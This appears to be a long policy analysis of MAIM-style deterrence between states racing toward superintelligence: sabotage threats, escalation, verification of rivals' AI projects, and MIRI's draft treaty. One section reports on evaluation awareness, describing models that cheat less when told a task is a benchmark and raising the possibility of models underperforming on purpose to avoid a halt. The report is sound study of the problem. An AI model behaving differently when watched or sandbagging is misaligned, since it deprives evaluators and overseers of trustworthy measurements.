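The next premise is that large AI projects are easy to disrupt. They need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres that give off too much heat to be easily put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would slow it down in the race.

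Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that governments with this much to fear and the means to act will threaten to disable their rivals' projects. A project can expect an attack "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". This is a prediction about how governments will behave, not a legal test, but it works like a self-judging clause with no tribunal to check good faith. The rival's belief is enough to prompt an attack, even if it is as mistaken as American beliefs about Iraq's weapons were.

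The word "any" also leaves the decision to whichever rival is most afraid. If five governments watch a harmless project, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. The United States and China could agree on what is acceptable and still face sabotage by Russia. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI.

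### Keeping attacks limited

The proposal includes an escalation ladder in which a government would begin with covert sabotage and could move on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest step would give the other side a chance to back down.

Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend measures to make attacks less likely and less harmful. Countries would build large data centres in remote places, so that an attack killed fewer people and did not look like the start of a wider war. They would let rivals inspect these sites, perhaps with the help of AI, and verify where advanced chips were, so that no country had to rely on spying alone. They would agree not to harden their projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could see as preparation for a bid for dominance.

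The restraint on hardening shows how far MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it protects its missiles to ensure that enough survive. Under MAIM, governments act before a rival has the dangerous capability, and stability depends on leaving their own projects exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They call MAIM pre-emption, though much of it would be prevention in the usual legal sense. They also argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. The law of self-defence would allow this only under a much broader definition of armed attack.

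Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective and that MAIM lacks or may lack. For example, a nuclear launch is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming, knows who did it and can almost certainly strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so it needs neither a surviving arsenal nor proof of who carried out an attack. That answers part of the objection, but recognising the danger correctly is at least as important for a government that acts first. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

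### Losing the programme either way

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, objected in 2025 that the threat might not deter anyone. A government that halts its AI programme suffers "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because it loses the programme either way. It may as well continue and hope the attack fails.

A simple calculation shows when this objection holds. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) represents the usual case for racing by giving a state 4 points if it races alone and 3 if nobody races. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes. Suppose sabotage succeeds with probability *q* and leaves the racing state with *s* points. Racing is then worth 4(1 − *q*) + *sq* on average, compared with 3 for holding back.

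If sabotage simply ends the programme, *s* is 3, and racing is the better choice unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If the state also loses the money and time it has spent, *s* is 2, and racing becomes the worse choice once *q* is above 50%. If *s* is still 2 but winning is worth 10 points instead of 4, *q* has to exceed 88% to deter racing. Sabotage therefore has to be more reliable to deter a government that believes winning is as valuable as *Superintelligence Strategy* describes.

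David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubts that sabotage could be reliable enough to deter. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he points out that a developer can restart a disrupted training run from an earlier saved version, and that even Stuxnet missed most of the centrifuges it could have damaged. In tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other covertly, and both keep making progress, but more slowly, though he admits that the sample is small. He concludes that a threat strong enough to deter would probably have to extend to targets outside AI, which would make a wider conflict more likely.

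Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a government that refuses to stop. That government would have to spend money on protection that could have gone to research, and it might avoid a recursion if its rivals made clear that they feared a recursion most. If it hardened its project anyway and rejected inspections, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions.

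The first two points seem right, but they support MAIM more as a way to slow a project than to halt it. The third is dangerous because Iraq's failure to cooperate fully also looked like confirmation.

### What would trigger an attack

A deterrent threat needs a red line, an act that will bring a response. MIRI's essay sets three conditions for a good one. Nobody should be able to do the dangerous thing without crossing it, rivals must be able to detect a crossing, and both sides must understand where it is. Abecassis thinks that an intelligence recursion makes a poor red line because it comes so late, possibly too late for anyone to respond. AI's contribution to research also grows smoothly, so a government could approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack.

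He also finds the plan for inspections circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could monitor these more easily, but some of AI's benefits would arrive later.

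In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts apply vague words such as "reasonable" all the time. Governments could clarify their red lines through regular talks and, if those failed, through early and limited attacks.

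Full autonomy is a clearer test than whether AI does "most" of a laboratory's research. But a laboratory could keep a few people to approve each new design and deny that its research was fully autonomous, even if those people never rejected a design.

The comparison with the courts is weak because under MAIM the rival, rather than a judge, applies the vague standard and decides whether a project is acceptable. The comparison with the power grid is also weak, because everybody notices a blackout but a recursion would begin inside a company's computers. Limited attacks meant as warnings can also fail if they are covert, because the target may blame a software fault for its failed training run.

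### Escalation to war

Wildeford and Delaney argue that a government might be too afraid of retaliation to carry out its threats. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. Physical attacks would be even more dangerous. Delaney notes that the United States might mistake a conventional Chinese long-range missile for a nuclear one.

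The RAND researchers worried more that governments would carry out their threats, perhaps because of bad intelligence. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr quotes their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other with near-paranoid intensity. He also doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

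Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these objections apply to any race to superintelligence. They argue that frightened governments with poor information might attack each other even if no one had proposed MAIM, and that inspections and a shared understanding of the ladder would make such attacks less likely.

This is a fair reply to critics who compare MAIM with a world in which nobody fears superintelligence. But MAIM could also add to the existing danger. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that norms will become more accepting of efforts to disrupt superintelligence projects, which could make it easier to order an attack on weak evidence. Their power grid example also counts against them. It suggests that fear of nuclear retaliation has deterred cyberattacks on infrastructure, and MAIM depends on governments being willing to launch such attacks.

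### A prediction and a policy

Wildeford and Delaney also complain that it is unclear whether MAIM is a prediction of sabotage or a recommendation of it. A commenter who defended MAIM in response to their essay conceded that the original paper could have been clearer. The commenter takes it to predict that states can cripple each other's large AI projects and have strong reasons to do so, and to recommend that states keep those projects vulnerable even as technology makes them easier to hide or protect. Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar distinction, presenting their measures as a way to turn unstructured pre-emption into something more stable.

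The recommendation depends heavily on the prediction that governments will sabotage each other's AI projects anyway. If they will, it makes sense to put data centres in remote places and agree on limits. If the prediction is wrong, encouraging leaders to prepare attacks and leave their own projects exposed could create the danger these measures are meant to control.

No government appears to have adopted MAIM or publicly named a level of AI capability that it would answer with sabotage. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither the United States nor China seemed to think this way. American officials assumed their country was ahead and could stay ahead. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts expected gradual competition, in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Either government may have secret plans, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies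 and cyber commands need little prompting to make them. But a plan can deter a rival only if the rival knows or suspects that it exists.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney quantifies the prediction for the case in which the United States leads and China might attack. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI development by at least six months and, if they do, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen.

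His figures also imply probabilities for the other outcomes:

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it, but its attacks do not cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| Attacks cause the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |
| Attacks cause the delay and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |

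For every three cases in which the attacks lead the United States to back down, there are two in which it suffers serious attacks and refuses. Not all of those refusals would end in war, but this is a high failure rate for a strategy between nuclear powers.

Delaney describes his premises as "largely independent", but his calculation does not require independence. He gives each later probability on the condition that the earlier premises hold, and these conditional probabilities can be multiplied even if the premises are closely related. Independence would matter if 70%, 60% and 60% were separate estimates for each premise. The chance that all three held could then be anything from zero, if they tended to exclude each other, to 60%, if they nearly always held together.

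The premises are probably related. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects strong retaliation. A reader commenting on the essay called the premises highly correlated and proposed 90%, 95% and 70%, or about 60% overall, for milder sabotage such as cyberattacks. For direct strikes, the reader lowered the 95% to 20%, which gives about 13% overall. Part of the gap between the reader's 60% and Delaney's 25% is due to different definitions, because mild sabotage might not cause a six-month delay.

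Delaney's second premise holds only if China attacks. His 25% estimate therefore also leaves out the result that MAIM's supporters most want, which is that the threat alone persuades the United States not to race. He mentions this possibility but does not give it a probability.

### Whether AI would overturn nuclear deterrence

The fear behind MAIM would be weaker if nuclear weapons could still protect a country from a rival with superintelligence. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that they could. To escape nuclear deterrence, a state would have to destroy or disable an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent could retaliate, or build an almost perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks neither is likely, even with AI far beyond human ability.

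A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at nearly the same moment. It would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could test the whole operation in advance. If 1,000 independent steps each had a 99.9% chance of working, there would be only a 37% chance that all of them worked. An attacker could survive some failures, but a few missed warheads could destroy several of its cities. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If missile defences became nearly perfect, the defender could try to smuggle weapons into the attacker's country.

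Fearon expects strong encryption and printed tables of random codes, used together, to protect the radio links that nuclear forces need. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported weaknesses in some current encryption, which make the encryption part of this protection look less secure. The printed codes should be much less affected because they do not depend on a hard mathematical problem.

He concludes that the fear of a rival developing advanced AI first does not justify costly or extreme measures. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. In his view, advanced AI is more likely to threaten security by helping individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons, which the United States and China share an interest in preventing.

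This is a strong answer to the fear of military domination, but it does not address the other half of MAIM's first premise, that AI systems could threaten security on their own initiative. Fearon says he has no considered view on that threat, and a nuclear arsenal would not obviously deter a system that had escaped its developer's control.

Governments might also attack because they wrongly believe that AI will overturn deterrence. In a series of RAND exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought advanced AI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response. That response would have required bypassing the US government's normal processes, which are among the few checks on a mistaken judgment.

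### Alternatives to threats of sabotage

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller, one of MAIM's early critics, describes three ways to avert an attack on an AI programme. The first is to protect the programme by hiding, hardening or duplicating its parts, or to weaken the attacker before it can strike. Most of the cost comes up front, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. The second is to threaten retaliation, which is difficult if nobody can tell who carried out the attack. Threatening the attacker's own AI programme may not be enough either, because a country that is losing the race could gain from an exchange that damages both programmes. The third is to reassure and reward the rival, for example by sharing technology, so that it has less reason to attack.

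These approaches can conflict. Mueller lists deliberate vulnerability, as in MAIM, among the possible forms of reassurance, but a country cannot make its data centres both as safe and as exposed as possible. The United States would also find it hard to make its AI sector vulnerable enough, since it is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to private companies.

Mazarr favours a "Resilient Equilibrium" based on protection and reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would gather as much intelligence as possible on the other's progress and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Above all, they would make their AI systems, infrastructure and wider societies better able to withstand attacks and accidents. He compares this to the protected nuclear forces of the Cold War, which made a first strike pointless.

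His plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country control. That may still prove right, but the pace of progress in 2026 makes it harder to rely on. A government that sees a rival automate its research as quickly as Anthropic did that year may not wait to find out whether the next step is small.

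Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose something similar for the United States alone. The country would make its AI sector more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster however the race went. They say the strategy is not meant to restrict the pace of AI progress. It could therefore reduce the danger of war without helping to halt a project that its developer might lose control of.

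The leading country could also show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, object that Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss trust without considering how a state might earn it. Among other measures, the United States could make public commitments that would be damaging to break, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI models follow.

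A state may not need to reassure its rivals completely, because they are uncertain about several things at once. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that AI can bring decisive military superiority, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first if so, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy their government. Multiplied together, these put the overall danger at 12.5%, above the 10% at which a government would attack in the earlier example about nuclear programmes. If American restraint lowered the last estimate to 30%, the overall danger would fall to 7.5%, below that threshold.

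Patell and Guest recognise that such promises may not last. A country that suddenly became far more powerful would have less to fear from breaking them, and its future leaders might have different aims. Even a promise that rivals fully believed would not help if they mainly feared that the United States would lose control of the AI.

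## What one state can know of another's AI project

A government that threatens to disable a rival's AI project has to find out what is happening inside buildings it cannot enter. It can count chips, photograph data centres, read what laboratories publish, test the models they release and recruit their employees. Hardware is easiest to observe, but better training methods and the use of AI to do a laboratory's own research may matter more, and they leave few traces outside the laboratory.

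### Chips, buildings and electricity

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so sales records and smuggling cases give a government a rough idea of how many its rival has. Satellite images show large data centres under construction, and the size of their power supply indicates how many chips they could run.

These facts set an upper limit on how much training the rival can do. The amount of computation used to train a model is the number of chips, times their speed, times the share of that speed they achieve, times how long they run. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, working at 40% of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. An outsider can estimate the number of chips and their speed, but the chips might spend nine tenths of those 100 days answering customers' questions, which would make the training run only a tenth as large.

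In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) survey ways to check what a rival's chips are doing. They think power consumption would probably not reveal this reliably if a well-resourced state tried to disguise it. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because hidden sites may be hard to find and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each have as many chips as the 100,000-chip cluster above, though slow connections between them would waste some of their capacity.

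A developer with nothing to hide will usually avoid that waste and build a few large data centres, but a government cheating on a halt might accept it. Hardware may therefore become harder to observe once a halt begins, and a government that can track its rival's data centres today should not assume it could catch a violation later.

Scher and Thiergart describe several remedies. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras. New chips could report their location by measuring how long signals take to reach known servers, although a state that extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Another option is to divide chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group but a very slow one to the outside. The chips could still run trained models, but they could not exchange data between groups fast enough for an efficient large training run. All of these methods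 need some cooperation from the country under observation.

### Progress without new hardware

Arnold argued in AI Frontiers in August 2025 that MAIM relies too heavily on computing power, chips and data centres as signs of progress. New algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data could be just as important. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which cost considerably less to develop than the leading American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations, and many American developers, said it had surprised them.

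If a laboratory learns to reach the same capability with a third of the computing power, its 100,000 chips can do what 300,000 did before, and satellite images of the site will look the same. DeepSeek released its model, so foreigners could study it, but a laboratory that kept a similarly efficient model for its own research would give no comparable notice.

Outsiders can estimate software progress in retrospect. Epoch AI uses statistics on models' test scores and the computing power used to train them to work out how much of the improvement came from better software. The method needs scores and reasonable estimates of computing power, so it is much less useful for secret models.

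Published scores also become less informative as models improve. On MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. GPT-4o reached 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating. The smaller gains after GPT-4 were therefore weak evidence that progress was slowing, though a foreign analyst might have read them that way.

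The use of AI inside a laboratory is even harder to track. Outsiders know that Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from under 1% to 26% in six months because Anthropic published the figure. A government preparing to break a halt would presumably not publish such figures.

### Insiders and spies

An insider could report how much research AI is doing, or whether a new training method works. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, and note strong precedents for them. But one engineer may know only one team's work, and may exaggerate to impress a foreign government, as did the defector who claimed Iraq had mobile weapons factories.

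Arnold thinks China can learn about American AI projects more easily than the United States can learn about Chinese ones, because security at American laboratories is "shockingly lax", while leading Chinese companies have close ties to a government that watches its citizens much more freely. Chinese companies release many of their models openly, so the United States can test those thoroughly, but it learns little that way about what the companies have kept back.

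Spying can also create some of the danger it is supposed to reduce. A spy who copies a rival's training method to judge its progress can also give the method to laboratories at home, and the rival cannot tell which purpose the theft served. Arnold adds that a government that fears sabotage has reason to spread false information understating its progress. If its rival detects the deception, honest reports will also be harder to believe.

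### The dispute over perplexity

A model's perplexity would reveal more than chip counts do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using it to compare companies' models and inform shared safety standards. He suggested that developers promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

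Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point, the model gives a probability *p* to the word, or piece of a word, that comes next. The average of −ln *p* is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. A lower figure means better prediction. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

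The figures OpenAI released show why outsiders would want this information. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. The paper dates the change to February. OpenAI published the data on 22 November, so a government without a source inside the company might have waited nine months to see it. The figures could be misleading, since OpenAI used a small set of test data. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

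Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but pointed out that loss covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It does not measure reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems.

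That omission is large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that Kaplan's comparison also includes GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz reads the OpenAI data as showing that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

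Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studies models whose weights are public. It estimates that capability among models with the same perplexity rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a range from 35% to 75%. If that also applies to the leading laboratories, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a government that watched only perplexity would miss about half of the progress.

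Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game, because a developer could change its training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model can still be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur.

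A subtler version could be hard to notice. Suppose a developer trains its model to give a symbol that makes up 1% of the test text a probability 1,000 times too low. Log-perplexity would rise by 0.01 × ln 1,000, or about 0.07. If OpenAI's figures use the same units, the increase would hide about five months of progress at the 2026 pace.

Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors could catch crude tricks by reading the training code and data, and by training the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. They support the proposal despite its faults, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, and they note that Pachocki did not name one. This omission is serious when the parties are rival governments. The auditors would need to see the secrets each laboratory most wants to protect, and they might still disagree over whether an unusual training method was a trick or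 a real improvement.

Even if laboratories honestly observed a limit on perplexity, they could keep discovering better methods without using them in a large training run, and the limit would not reveal that progress. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company that later broke the limit could then catch up very quickly.

### Models that recognise a test

Testing the finished model avoids some of these problems, but the model may behave differently during a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

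A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave normally, so that figure alone does not invalidate the results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested for an effect on behaviour by giving models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when told in an added first line that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it tentative.

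Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped one of its choices, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of how much, or in which direction, the model's behaviour had changed.

These findings concern how models behave more than what they can do. But a halt condition based on capability would have a similar weakness if a model did badly on purpose when it recognised a test. A developer that wanted to avoid a halt could train its model to do this. A foreign government would also have to confirm that the model it tested was the one its rival was using. Scher and Thiergart describe secure hardware that could do this, although existing chips may not withstand an attack by a state.

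### One probability and two decisions

Suppose that 5% of rival projects have crossed the line for a halt, and that a government, using all the evidence it can gather, flags 90% of those and mistakenly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 projects, 50 have crossed the line, and the government flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 that have not. Only 45 of the 140 flagged projects, or about 32%, have crossed the line.

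This is an application of Bayes' rule. If *b* is the share of projects that have crossed (the base rate), *h* the share of those that the evidence flags, and *f* the share of the others that it flags, the chance that a flagged project has crossed is *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*). With *h* at 90% and *f* at 10%, the answer depends heavily on the base rate:

| Base rate | Chance that a flagged project has crossed | Chance that an unflagged project has crossed |
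|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 69% | 3% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |

Nobody has a record of earlier projects from which to calculate the base rate, so each government has to guess it. Two governments with the same evidence could put the chance at 8% and 69% because one trusts the rival more.

Reducing false alarms would help more than catching more violations. Raising *h* from 90% to 100% would increase the 32% only to 34%, while cutting *f* from 10% to 5% would increase it to 49%. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling chips and fears a bid for superintelligence, but China is preparing a national cloud computing service. Customer contracts confirming the cloud service would help more than another satellite image of the chips.

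Governments that agree on the 32% can also make different decisions. Under the rule used earlier for nuclear programmes, a government that expects a loss twice as bad as attacking would attack only if the probability were above 50%, so it waits. A government that plans for the worst case compares only the worst result of waiting with the worst result of attacking, and attacks because the first is twice as bad. It would also attack an unflagged project with a 0.6% chance of having crossed, so better intelligence would not change its decision.

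Worst-case planning can favour waiting rather than an attack if leaders think an attack could start a nuclear war and consider that worse than a rival's superintelligence. Their choice then depends on which disaster they fear more, and hardly at all on what the rival is doing.

### Several months to look again

A government may have time to check more than once. Large clusters are hard to hide, information leaks from laboratories, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect months or years to pass between the start of an intelligence recursion and superintelligence. If a second check is independent of the first and equally accurate, a positive result raises the probability from 32% to 81%, and a negative result lowers it back to 5%.

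This is the best reply to Arnold, and a good one as long as progress remains slow enough. He doubts that spies and inspectors could keep up with a sudden breakthrough, and states may have less time to respond as AI speeds up research. Large clusters may also be a less reliable warning than they were. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that later stages of training could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, in which case other states couldn't detect the project by looking for a huge new pretraining run.

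Inspections would be the most useful second check. Most of the verification methods that Scher and Thiergart survey still need years of development, but they think countries could probably verify many AI agreements soon if they had to, given strong political will and some help from the inspected countries. A government whose harmless project has caused alarm has a good reason to let inspectors in. It may still keep them out to protect its laboratories' secrets, and its rival would then have to decide how far to treat the refusal as evidence of a dangerous project.

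## A draft treaty that licenses each party to act

Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence applies when a government suspects a forbidden AI project and cannot get inspectors in. Any party may then sabotage, seize or bomb the project's hardware without first asking anyone's permission.

The idea predates the draft. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called in Time for an international moratorium on frontier AI. He wrote that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", a line that Abecassis quotes in MIRI's essay on MAIM. Yudkowsky had in mind countries outside the agreement.

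### From fifteen judges to two

MIRI published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* in 2025 on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. MIRI calls the text a starting point and admits that it may contain "foolish mistakes". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) later reworked it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

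Both versions ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a limit that many existing models exceeded. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must be kept in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues favour numerical limits because they prevent disputes over wording, such as the one over "most" in the earlier example.

The articles on Protective Actions and withdrawal barely changed between the two versions, but the body that oversees them did.

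| | Website draft | Later draft |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China at first |
| Approving an inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Finding a violation | Majority | Apparently consensus |
| Review of a Protective Action | By the Council, which reports to a conference of all parties | By the Council alone |

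The smaller Council could decide faster, and Scher and colleagues think it reflects who leads in AI. But it also seems to let either country block a finding against itself. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a shorter conference version in July under the same title. They left out the treaty's articles and, on enforcement, wrote only that countries could go beyond sanctions to "other means at their disposal". The main text of the full report uses the same words, so the wording is not a retreat from Article XII.

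### What Article XII allows

A party may act when there is "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty's limits, or imminently intends to. The target can be another party, a country that never joined, or a private group. Under another article, unauthorised training above the limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. A company that secretly trained a translation model above the limits would therefore qualify as a target, whatever it intended. The assumption does not cover a government that only hides chips.

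The action must be necessary and proportionate, and a last resort. A party should first try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". The party must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", and it may not use the action to take territory or change a government.

When a party acts, or as soon as security permits, it must publish a statement that explains its protective purpose, identifies the activities and assets it is targeting, sets out the conditions under which it will stop, and commits it to stopping once they are met. It must end the action if the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ceased, if the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the hardware, or if the party itself decides that the threat is over.

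The other parties promise not to retaliate against "measured" Protective Actions and not to treat those that meet the requirements as aggression. The Executive Council then reviews what happened. If it finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions against the state that acted. The listed remedies do not include compensation for a country that has lost a harmless data centre.

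The acting party therefore decides first, and the Council gets involved afterwards. Scher and colleagues hope that parties will wait for a ruling because the treaty's deadlines are short, but they concede that "no agreement can prevent a party" from doing what it thinks its security requires.

Article XII is still not a self-judging clause, because it requires that credible evidence exist. A party that acts without it breaks the treaty, even if it is sincere. The promise not to retaliate likewise covers only actions that meet the requirements. But the target will also judge for itself whether an action met them, and is likely to conclude that it did not.

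### A hidden cluster

Suppose the later draft is in force, and American intelligence suspects that China is hiding 10,000 H100 chips in a building that China describes as a weather centre. The United States raises its concern. China has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain, and it replies that the building is used for weather forecasting. The United States then asks the Council for a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice. The Council must approve the inspection by consensus, so China blocks it by voting no.

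China has broken no rule, because it owes inspectors access only after the Council has called for an inspection. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the members of the treaty's own council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Under MIRI's website draft, a majority could have approved the inspection over China's objection, although China would still have had a say in choosing the inspectors.

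The refusal is not a ground for Protective Action either, because Article XII covers violations of the articles on training, chips and research, but not the one on inspections. China's vote therefore matters only as evidence of a violation that Article XII does cover. Suppose the United States already put the chance of such a violation at 32%, as in the earlier example of a flagged project. If guilty governments refuse 90% of inspections, and innocent ones refuse 45% to protect their secrets, the refusal raises the chance to just under half. The draft does not define "credible", so the United States could argue that this probability meets the standard, while China could object that it is only a guess.

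The exception for urgent cases would be easy to invoke. Working at 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s perform 10²⁴ operations in about three days, less time than China has to answer the first question. The United States could reasonably say that it had no time for sanctions. But 10²⁴ is a deliberately cautious limit. The same chips would need about a month to perform 10²⁵ operations, a level that GPT-4 was the first model to pass, according to MIRI's *Summary*. A low limit guards against a danger whose threshold nobody knows precisely, but it also lets a state use force long before anyone could show that force was needed.

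If the United States then sabotages the building and publishes its statement, China can answer that the action was unnecessary and that China is therefore free to retaliate. The Council reviews the case, but apparently cannot find against either country without that country's vote. The League's court solved this problem in the Mosul dispute by excluding the disputants' votes, but the draft has no such rule. The procedure would work much better against a third country, because the United States and China could order an inspection together and treat a refusal as a breach.

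### What is left of the right to leave

Article XV lets a party withdraw under the same "extraordinary events" test as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but with 12 months' notice instead of three. During that year the departing state must help the others certify that it will be unable to build or run dangerous AI. It must place all its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment under Council-approved control or permanently disable them. After it leaves, other countries may still take Protective Actions against it.

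A member can keep using existing AI models on monitored chips, so a government that left would be worse off than one that stayed. Scher and colleagues accept this, writing that the other parties would regard a state that withdraws as giving up its right to AI infrastructure. The state may stop attending meetings and admitting inspectors, but it can do almost nothing that membership prevented, so the term "right to withdraw" seems to overstate its freedom.

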